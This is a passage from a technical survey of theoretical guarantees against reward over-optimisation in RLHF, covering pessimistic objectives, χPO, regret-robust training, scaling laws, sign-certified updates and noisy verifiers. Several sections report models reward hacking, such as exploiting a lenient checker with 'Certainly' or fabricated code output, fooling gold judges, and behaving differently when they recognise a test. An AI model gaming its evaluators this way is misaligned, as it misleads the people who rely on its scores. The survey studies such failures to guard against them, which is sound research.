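If the adversary can move first without changing the result, the same substitution works for the pessimistic objective. Almost all the terms cancel, leaving the DPO loss plus ηβ times the average of −log π over the baseline policy's responses. The second term is an ordinary supervised loss that trains the model to imitate the baseline. Liu and colleagues use the labellers' preferred responses as the baseline.

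Their smallest example has three possible responses and one comparison. DPO drives the loser's probability to zero but does not determine how to divide the rest between the winner and the third response, which was never compared. It may give each of them half, even if the third response is worthless. The supervised term gives all the probability to the winner.

Letting the adversary move first is safe if the set of reward functions is convex, which roughly means that the average of any two functions in the set is also in it. Linear rewards satisfy this condition, but Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that real language models do not. They construct a case where DPO with a supervised loss loses the guarantee. The original theorem still holds because it concerns the version in which the policy moves first, but developers can't easily run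 that version.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues obtain pessimism from a chi-squared penalty instead, and the argument is short when there is a separate reward model. Let e be the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward under the reference policy, and let C(π) now stand for the chi-squared divergence plus 1. The proxy's error under π is at most e · √C(π), and for any β above zero

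e · √C(π) ≤ β · C(π) + e²/(4β).

The proxy return minus the right-hand side is therefore a lower estimate of the true return. Since e²/(4β) is the same for every policy, a developer who maximises the proxy return minus β · C(π) is being pessimistic. The one-line proof then gives

regret ≤ 2β · C(π*) + e²/(2β).

The bound no longer depends on the learned policy's coverage, so the data only need to cover one good policy. If β = e/(2√C(π*)), the bound is 2e · √C(π*).

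In the A/B/C example, e is about 0.038 and C(π*) is 2, so the regret is at most 0.107. The policy that maximises the penalised return picks A 99.1% of the time and C 0.9% of the time, and its actual regret is about 0.009. The bound for plain maximisation would include the coefficient for always choosing C, which is 1,000.

The algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO and, like DPO, needs no separate reward model. DPO's implied reward is β · log z, where z = π/π₀. χPO uses β · (z + log z) and limits how large the implied reward differences can be. The z term comes from the chi-squared penalty, and the log term comes from an added KL penalty, which keeps every probability above zero so that the policy still determines the reward. The z term also limits how much more likely the policy can make a response. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, a KL penalty alone can let a response become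 e²⁰, or about 500 million, times as likely as under π₀, while the mixed penalty limits the increase to roughly 1 + 1/β = 21 times.

With a suitable β, the regret of χPO relative to any policy π is at most a constant times

V · e^(2R) · √(C(π) · log(|Π|/δ)/n),

where |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent and V, which is at least R, limits the differences in implied reward. The theorem assumes that both responses in each pair come from the reference policy and that the model can represent the best policy under the mixed penalty.

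The right β depends on the coverage of the unknown target policy, and Huang and colleagues know of no way to find it from data. If β is chosen without regard to coverage, the bound still shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, but it scales with C(π) instead of √C(π).

They also construct a problem where χPO's regret shrinks as 1/√n and DPO's only as 1/log n, whatever β DPO uses. Ignoring constants, a million comparisons would bring these to 0.001 and 0.07. In a small summarisation experiment with β = 0.005 and four passes over the data, χPO had a win rate of 51.6% and DPO 0.5%. At the usual settings of β = 0.05 and one pass, the rates were 56.5% and 55.8%. χPO fell to 48.0% after four passes at β = 0.05, so the penalty weakened over-optimisation but did not remove it.

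The table compares the three bounds for rewards between 0 and R, taking V = R. The table omits constants from each bound, so the factors can't be used to rank the methods.

| Bound | Rate | Factor from reward range | At R = 1 | At R = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | √(d/n) | 1/γ | 5.1 | 405 |
| Liu and colleagues | √(log M/n) | (1+e^R)² | 13.8 | 164,000 |
| Huang and colleagues | √(log\|Π\|/n) | V · e^(2R) | 7.4 | 977,000 |

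### What fresh comparisons add

Pessimism steers the policy away from responses whose rewards are uncertain, so it can't reveal that a rare response is excellent. If people can label new comparisons during training, uncertainty becomes a reason to try a response. Zhu and colleagues describe a simple rule for choosing comparisons, which is to pick the two responses whose difference in features the data cover least well. In the A/B/C example, the first comparison chosen this way would include C. A hundred comparisons between A and C would measure the difference between them with a standard error of about 0.23, compared with the proxy's error of 1.2.

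The rule assumes that the developer can produce C on demand. With a language model, the policy itself has to generate the response, so online methods often use optimism, favouring policies that might be better than they look. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier result by Xie and colleagues, who reverse the sign of the supervised term in the DPO objective. The term then pushes the policy away from familiar responses, and the resulting online guarantee doesn't need the convexity condition.

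An optimistic policy will sometimes choose bad responses, but labellers see them and the next fit of the reward model corrects the mistake. Optimism is therefore reasonable while the outputs go only to labellers. Pessimism is still safer for a finished policy that will answer users without further feedback. Huang and colleagues also note that collecting feedback during training is costly and often impractical.

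### Guarding against regret instead of low reward

Pessimism can be too cautious if it ignores how well the alternatives would have done. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore minimise the worst-case regret over a set of plausible rewards instead of maximising the worst-case return. For each prompt, the set contains every reward whose errors, added up over all responses, total at most b. The worst-case regret of π is then

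b + max over responses of (r̂(y) − b · π(y)) − Ĵ(π),

where Ĵ(π) is the proxy return. A response adds to the worst case if its proxy reward is high and the policy rarely chooses it. The best policy therefore spreads some probability over the highest-scoring responses, and over more of them as b grows.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks all responses correctly, this regret-based policy has at least as high a true return as the policy that maximises the worst-case return. It can do worse if the ranking is wrong, as in the A/B/C example. The proxy's errors there total 1.2, and with b = 1.2 the regret-based policy picks C half the time, A a third and B a sixth, for a true return of 0.47. The return-based policy picks each response a third of the time, for a true return of 0.6. Both returns are below the reference policy's 0.899, because the set allows errors of the same size on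 common and rare responses.

Weighting each error by how often the response appears in the data fixes this for the return-based policy, but not for the regret-based one. The weighted error is 0.0012, and with that as the limit, the return-based policy picks C only 0.2% of the time. The regret-based policy picks C about 58% of the time, because the data contain so few comparisons with C that it could be far better than A, and a policy that never chose it would then have a large regret. Minimising worst-case regret can therefore favour the responses that pessimism avoids. Wang and colleagues compare the two regret bounds only among policies that stay close to the initial one, which may exclude a policy that always chooses C.

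In their experiments, a 0.5-billion-parameter language model was trained against one reward model, while a second, held-out model stood in for the true reward. At its best point, the regret-based method improved the held-out score by 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 0.79 for the return-based method. The comparison did not include the KL and chi-squared penalties from the previous section.

The theory explains this result less well than it seems to. The default budget in the code corresponds to b = 2.5 times the number of possible responses. With this budget, the exact solution would spread probability almost evenly over every string of tokens. The algorithm avoids this because it works only with small groups of responses that the policy has just generated. Its success supports using a bonus to keep the policy from concentrating too soon more than it supports the regret bound.

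### Bounds that a developer could calculate

Most of these bounds depend on the unknown coverage of the best policy. In *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to state the estimation error in terms of the dataset and the fitted parameters. When the reward is nonlinear, their bound shrinks to zero as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, while the earlier bound of Zhu and colleagues contains a term that stays positive however many comparisons people make.

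For a linear reward, the new bound has explicit constants. If the comparisons cover every feature, the root-mean-square error in reward differences is at most

(1/γ) · √((d + 2√(d · log(2/δ)) + 2 · log(2/δ))/n).

The last layer of LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features, according to the survey by Liu, Shi and Sun. With that many features and 300,000 comparisons, the bound at 95% confidence is about 0.61 if no reward difference exceeds 1, and about 49 if differences can reach 6. The second bound is useless because it is larger than any possible error.

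For nonlinear rewards, the comparisons must cover every direction in which the parameters could change. Each comparison covers only one, so there must be at least as many comparisons as parameters. A reward model with 8 billion trainable parameters would need at least 8 billion comparisons. The theorem also requires the parameters to stay within a limited range and numerical limits on how sharply the reward curves as the parameters change. A developer could meet these conditions by training only a small final layer, but then the true reward has to be linear in the features that the rest of the network supplies.

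### Do the shared assumptions hold?

The guarantees assume that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with a single true reward. If people disagree, the fitted reward can rank responses in the wrong order even with unlimited data. Suppose that 70% of labellers value one response 3 points above another, and the other 30% value it 10 points below. The response is worse by 0.9 points on average, but it wins about 67% of comparisons, so the fitted difference is +0.7. Pessimism can't correct this, because more data shrink the confidence set around the wrong value.

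Preferences can also go in a circle, with A usually beating B, B beating C and C beating A. No reward function describes such preferences. Huang and colleagues drop the Bradley–Terry assumption and look for a policy that no other policy would beat on average. They prove that data covering a single good policy is no longer enough. A version of χPO in which the policy plays against itself still has a guarantee, but the data must also cover policies near the target.

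The model must also be able to represent the true reward, or an equivalent policy. A larger model makes this more plausible but weakens the bound. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so log|Π| can be as large as 11 billion, and √(log|Π|/n) falls below 1 only with more than 11 billion comparisons. This is a crude measure of complexity, since many settings behave alike, but nobody has identified a much smaller class that is known to include the true reward.

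The bound R has to hold for the true reward, so clipping the reward model's output isn't enough. The Bradley–Terry model fixes the true reward's units. If people prefer a good answer to gibberish 99.99% of the time, the two rewards differ by about 9.2, so R is at least 9.2 and e^(2R) is at least about 100 million. Rescaling the rewards to make R smaller would change the predicted choices. Removing gibberish from the set of possible responses would help, but only if the policy could never produce it.

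The last requirement is a margin of the right size. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not be directly usable with neural networks and suggest approximations, including penalties that keep the policy close to the reference, but someone still has to choose the strength of the penalty. Wang and colleagues use the held-out reward model that stands in for the true reward, both to set their budget in a small pilot and to tune the other settings. A developer without such a stand-in would have to pick a margin without knowing whether the true reward lies inside it, and the proofs apply only if it does.

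## Do the guarantees hold for RLHF as it is practised?

The theorems apply to any training run that meets their conditions, but a developer can seldom show that a run meets them, because most of the conditions concern the true reward of responses that nobody has scored. Experiments with a known stand-in for the true reward show how over-optimisation usually unfolds, but they don't establish a limit on how bad it can get. Scoring the trained policy's own outputs gives a guarantee that needs much weaker assumptions, but it covers only average quality under the test conditions.

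### Which inputs can a developer obtain?

| Required input | Guarantee that uses it | Measure, estimate or assume? |
|---|---|---|
| Largest reward error over all responses | Regret of at most 2ε per decision | Assume. Finding one large error refutes a claimed limit, but no sample can confirm it. |
| Angle between the projected rewards | Early stopping | Assume for language models. Experts could measure it in a small environment by scoring every state and action. |
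| Coverage of the trained policy | Bounds from average error on the data | Estimate. Samples show typical probability ratios but may miss the largest. |
| Coverage of the best policy | Pessimism | Assume, because nobody has the best policy. |
| Correlation under the reference policy | Improvement under a chi-squared penalty | Estimate from trusted scores of the reference policy's responses. |
| Tails of the reward error | Improvement under a KL penalty | Estimate the common part from trusted scores and assume the rest. |
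| A model class that contains the true reward | Pessimism | Assume. A poor fit can refute it, but a good fit can't confirm it. |

Correlation comes closest to being measurable, because it is an average over responses that the developer can sample. Suppose people score 10,000 reference responses in the A/B/C example, where the proxy overrates the worthless response C, and ten of them are C. With 95% confidence, C's probability is at most about 0.0017. If no error exceeds 1.2, the proxy's mean squared error is at most about 0.0024. If the variance of the true reward is also known, the result of Laidlaw and colleagues on prediction error implies a correlation of at least 0.77. The actual correlation is 0.93, but 0.77 is enough for the KL-penalised policy at β = 0.1 to pass their test for improvement over the reference policy.

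The test also requires the chi-squared divergence of the trained policy, which is harder to estimate because a few responses with huge probability ratios can dominate it. Best-of-N sampling avoids this problem because no probability ratio can exceed N, so the chi-squared divergence is at most N − 1.

### Language models don't follow the steepest path

Karwowski and colleagues use steepest ascent to explain Goodharting. Critics have correctly objected that reinforcement learning on language models works very differently, and this difference can reverse the effect of the first step.

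From the reference policy in the A/B/C example, steepest ascent moves probability from B to C, so the true return falls at once. With a KL penalty, the exact solution instead moves nearly all the probability that leaves B to A as the penalty weakens, and the true return rises. This is because each response's probability changes at a rate proportional to its current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's average reward. This product is 0.5 × 0.0996 = 0.0498 for A and 0.001 × 0.2996 = 0.0003 for C.

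This path never reaches a boundary, because every probability stays above zero. The true return still peaks near β = 0.09 and then collapses, so Goodharting doesn't require the sharp turns that Karwowski and colleagues use to explain it. Real training follows neither path exactly. A language model uses the same parameters for all its responses, so an update that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of many others.

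The objection does not affect Karwowski and colleagues' test for a safe step or the regret bounds for a finished policy, because neither depends on the path training takes. It does weaken results about the exact optimum of an objective, which training only approaches.

### Does the word "provable" mislead?

Another critic objected to the claim of "provably avoiding Goodharting" because mathematical precision can make a theorem look like a description of the messy real world. This is a fair complaint about how people summarise such results. There is a proof that the stopping rule prevents Goodharting if the angle is at most 30°, but no proof that it does so unconditionally. The proof also applies only to code that implements the rule correctly, and the published pseudocode reverses the key inequality.

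A theorem is still useful after a failure, even if nobody can check its conditions. If a policy gets worse under a correctly coded stopping rule, the angle must have been larger than the developer assumed. The remedy is then to improve the reward model, since changing the optimiser would not fix the cause.

### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

Nobody can plot a real policy's true return during training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this problem by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses, optimised against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

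Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. They fitted the gain in gold reward with two curves:

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-N sampling
- d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning

Here a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

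*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) says the gold model is usually much larger than the proxies because human preferences are too complex for a reward model of limited size to capture fully. It also notes that larger proxies and more data reduced over-optimisation in the 2022 experiments. Gao and colleagues found a clear rule for how a and b change with the proxy's size, but no equally clear rule for the amount of data.

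### How much do more comparisons help?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a rule for data. Their theory treats the gold reward of each response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In the simplest version, where every response is a candidate for every prompt, no method that uses M comparisons and stays within a KL divergence of K can gain more than

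σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1+2M)})

on average. The limit for M follows because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about the others. The best of 2M normal draws lies at most about σ√(2·ln 2M) above the mean. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 therefore raises the limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They evaluated the proxies on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. But ln M explained 99.0%, so this result doesn't distinguish between the two logarithmic rules. When the labels included random noise, ln M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. For the larger proxies with noise-free labels, √(ln M) fitted significantly better.

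In their formula, the gold reward levels off rather than falling. Their proof that a policy can reach the limit, up to a constant, uses a proxy equal to the expected gold reward given the data. Optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the expected gold reward. The falls in measured curves must therefore come from proxies that are worse than this ideal, and the theory gives no estimate of how much worse a trained network will be.

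The suggested KL budget of about ln M also doesn't carry over well to reinforcement learning. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained summarisation policies against a proxy and found that the gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100. Even for 2.3 million comparisons, the largest number they tried, ln M is only about 15. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning changes the text in many ways that raise the KL divergence without affecting the text's quality. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted samples from the reference policy instead of training new policies, and choosing the best of 8,192 samples gives a KL divergence of only about 8.

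### What the curves say about worst cases

An over-optimisation curve gives a lower limit on the reward error, while a regret bound requires an upper limit. If the proxy return rises by p and the gold return falls by g between two checkpoints, the average error (proxy minus gold) has risen by p + g, so the errors on individual responses must span a range at least that wide. In the A/B/C example, moving from β = 0.1 to β = 0.02 raises the proxy return by 0.22 and lowers the true return by 0.94. The errors must therefore span at least 1.16, which is close to the actual 1.2.

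A curve that never falls doesn't show that the errors are small. Training may not have reached the responses that the proxy overrates, though it might with another random seed or a longer run. The curve also averages over prompts, so a collapse on one prompt in a thousand barely changes it.

The gold model is an imperfect substitute for human raters. Its scores are consistent, while people tire and change their minds, and it may resemble the proxies in ways that people don't. The experiments show that over-optimisation occurs under controlled conditions and how data and model size affect it. They don't test whether a reward learned from real people stays within the error that a theorem assumes.

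### Certifying the direction of each update

Ono and colleagues propose a method that makes its check during training. Many algorithms for training language models sample a group of responses to a prompt and subtract the group's average reward from each response's reward. The difference is called the advantage, and the update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. They argue that reward hacking often begins when the proxy reward gives the advantage the wrong sign.

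Correct signs do guarantee progress in an idealised case. Suppose training can adjust each response's score separately and uses the exact gradient, and write π(y) for the probability of response y. A small update then changes the true return in proportion to

Σ π(y)² · (true advantage of y) · (proxy advantage of y).

If the two advantages never have opposite signs, no term is negative, so the true return can't fall. A neural network's responses share parameters, so this argument doesn't cover real training.

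The method, SignCert-PO, asks how much the reward model would have to change before a sign flipped. Assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features from the model's last layer, and let only the weights change. A response's advantage is then the dot product of the weights with the difference between its features and the group's average features. If that difference has length L, changing the weights by a distance t can change the advantage by at most t · L. The sign is therefore safe as long as the weights move by less than

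radius = |advantage| / L.

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/radius, which gives the advantage's worst value when the weights may move by up to ε. With ε = 0.3, a response with an advantage of 0.2 and L = 0.5 has a radius of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and its advantage shrinks to 0.05. Another response has a larger advantage, 0.6, but unusual features, with L = 3. Its radius is 0.6/3 = 0.2 and its adjusted advantage is −0.3, so training now makes it less likely.

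The proof covers the radius and the adjusted advantage, but it doesn't show that the true reward is within ε of the proxy. The method sets ε so that a chosen share of the responses in each batch fails the test, not by estimating the proxy's error. If that share is 40%, the method reverses the updates for 40% of responses even when the reward model is perfect.

The measurements are encouraging. The table gives the trained policy's win rate against human-written responses, according to a gold judge. Dr.GRPO is the standard algorithm that SignCert-PO modifies.

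| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | Dr.GRPO | Best of three earlier remedies | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
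| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings. Responses with a larger radius also agreed with the gold model's signs more often, so the radius carries information about which updates to trust. But Ono and colleagues used the gold judge's win rate to tune every method, which a developer without a gold judge can't do. SignCert-PO also failed to prevent collapse when the KL penalty was very weak.

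Ono and colleagues acknowledge that a large error on one response can flip the signs of other responses' advantages by shifting the group average. This happens in the A/B/C example when a policy picks A 90% of the time and C 10%. The policy's average proxy reward is 1.02, so A has a proxy advantage of −0.02, although its true advantage is +0.1. The update therefore makes A less likely even though A's proxy reward is exactly right.

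### When the policy shapes its reward model's data

Developers often retrain the reward model on responses from the current policy, so the policy influences the next reward model. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) treat this as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model then fits the resulting data. Ordinary training ignores the second move, and the researchers prove that accounting for it adds a "steering" term to the gradient of the policy's return. This term measures how adding each response to the data would change the reward model, and how that change would affect the policy's average score.

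A simple case shows why the extra term can help. Suppose people give each response a numerical score, and the reward model can add a constant to all its outputs. If the model is retrained to minimise squared error on the policy's responses, its average output on them equals their average true score, since otherwise a different constant would fit better. The policy's return under the retrained model is therefore its true return, so training that accounts for the retraining optimises true return. Ordinary training may instead reinforce an overrated response until the next retraining corrects the score.

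This argument fails for pairwise comparisons, because a constant added to both rewards cancels out. Gauthier and colleagues extend the gradient formula to comparisons, but the formula still describes the proxy return after retraining, so it doesn't bound regret under the true reward. A policy that anticipates retraining might gain by producing data that lead the reward model to overrate it. The proofs also assume that the reward model's loss has a single lowest point and that retraining reaches it, which isn't generally true of large neural networks.

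The method lowers the scores of responses that the reward model overrates and raises the scores of those it underrates. One version needs the true preferences to do this. A "lookahead" version instead estimates the error from how the latest retraining changed the reward model's predictions.

The experiments tested both versions on a policy of 1 billion parameters, with another language model as the source of preferences. A separate model compared each version's answers with those of standard iterative RLHF on 817 questions. The version with access to the true preferences won 440 comparisons and lost 256. The lookahead version, which a developer could use in practice, won 242 and lost 201, with 374 ties. The paper gives a one-sided p-value of 0.029 for the lookahead version, but a two-sided test would give about 0.057, so the evidence that it improves on standard iterative RLHF is weak.

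Retraining can help or harm, depending on what the reward model can learn and which old data the developer keeps. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* found that over-optimisation diminished from round to round, whereas Gauthier and colleagues found collapse particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward. In their small-network experiment, they also retrained the reward model on only the 50 most recent samples.

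### Automatic checkers

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the learned reward with a checker that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the tests accept one wrong program, the reward error for that program is 1, the largest possible. The uniform bound then guarantees nothing, even if the checker is right about every other program.

Random mistakes are much less harmful than this suggests. Suppose a checker passes a wrong answer with probability f and rejects a correct one with probability m, whatever the answer looks like. The expected reward is then f for wrong answers and 1 − m for correct ones. With f = m = 0.2, these are 0.2 and 0.8. The uniform bound allows a regret of 0.4, but correct answers still have the higher expected reward, so a policy that maximises expected reward has no regret.

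Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model checkers in this way and correct the training signal for the two error rates. One standard correction replaces each reward with (reward − f)/(1 − f − m), where f is the share of wrong answers that pass and m is the share of correct answers that fail. With f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, a pass becomes 1.29 and a failure −0.14, so correct answers average 1 and wrong ones 0. But if the checker always accepts one particular wrong answer, the correction makes the problem worse by raising that answer's reward from 1 to 1.29.

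Persistent mistakes of this sort can ruin training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and usually kept its reasoning intact. Nearly every answer then passed, so the rewards gave little signal for improvement and accuracy levelled off. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code-like text and make up the output. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct checker.

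The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues found that accuracy could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. In another test, accuracy collapsed with a checker that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the correct value, but only plateaued with one that accepted them on both sides and so made more mistakes. The outcome depended on how often the model already produced the accepted mistake and how much reward it gained from it. This is the coverage problem again, since training can turn a rare mistake into the usual answer.

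Training does not always make a persistent mistake more common. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks, once with the roughly three original tests per task and once with about 105 generated tests per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. On new tasks, the two versions differed by only 0.2 points, and the 95% upper limit on the advantage of stronger tests was 0.75 points. About half of the wrongly accepted programs that Zhang audited contained real bugs. The model already made the same mistakes before training, and they didn't become more common over 400 steps. Longer training or a more capable model might give a different result.

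Before training, Zhang also sampled 16 programs per task and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These counts correlated strongly with where training later rewarded wrong programs (rank correlation 0.80). A developer can therefore use this check to find many weak tests before training, but it will miss mistakes that the initial model never makes.

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the type of error in the reward matters more than how often errors occur. Rule-based answer checkers mostly reject correct answers in unexpected formats, while language models that act as judges tend to accept wrong ones. In one study they describe, training against a judge collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. They also cite a checker that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one.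 An error rate measured before training may therefore not apply to the trained policy. Their evidence comes mainly from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used Qwen models.

### Scoring the finished policy

Since the conditions are so hard to check, a developer can instead measure the result. Draw 10,000 independent prompts from those the policy will face, generate one response to each, and have trusted people score every response between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded values strays from its expected value, gives a 95% margin of

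√(ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 10,000)) ≈ 0.0136.

The policy's mean true reward is therefore within about 0.014 of the average score, no matter how the developer trained the policy or how bad the proxy is. But the prompts must be independent. Ten responses to each of 1,000 prompts may be little better than 1,000 separate scores, which give a margin of 0.043.

The measurement also bounds regret, because no policy can average more than 1. Suppose the KL-penalised policy at β = 0.1 in the A/B/C example has a measured average equal to its true return, 0.964. With a one-sided margin of 0.012, its regret is at most about 0.048. The chi-squared guarantee gave a limit of about 0.047, but calculating it required the exact correlation between the two rewards. If even the best policy would average only 0.7, the bound from measurement can't fall much below 0.3. The developer can still compare the policy with the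 reference by scoring both on the same 10,000 prompts, which estimates the difference in their true returns to within about 0.027.

Direct scoring can also replace a stopping rule. A developer can score 10,000 fresh responses from each of 100 checkpoints and pick the best, and a margin of only 0.020 covers all 100 at once. But this takes a million labels and can select only from policies that training has already produced.

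Rare disasters are the most serious gap, because this test can miss them just as held-out tests of the reward model do. If none of the 10,000 responses is a disaster, the rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or about 300 disasters a day at a million responses a day. The scale from 0 to 1 also doesn't show how bad a disaster is. If the worst response scored −1,000, the margin of 0.0136 would grow to about 13.6.

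The guarantee also no longer applies when conditions change. If a tenth of real prompts are of a kind the test left out, a measured average of 0.95 could fall to about 0.86 with nothing else changed. An agent working with new tools or users can also change the situations it later faces. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes evidence that models can learn to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, so a policy may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

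Finally, the scores have to reflect the true reward. Collecting more labels averages out independent mistakes that favour no particular score, but not mistakes that scorers share. If 5% of responses deserve no marks and scorers give them full marks, the average is 0.05 too high, more than three times the margin. Optimisation can make such mistakes more common by favouring whatever looks good to a judge. Gupta and Joshi describe a case where policies trained against reasoning models also fooled the stronger "gold" judge that researchers used to evaluate them. Human scorers may be vulnerable too, particularly when an answer is long or technical and they have little time to check it.
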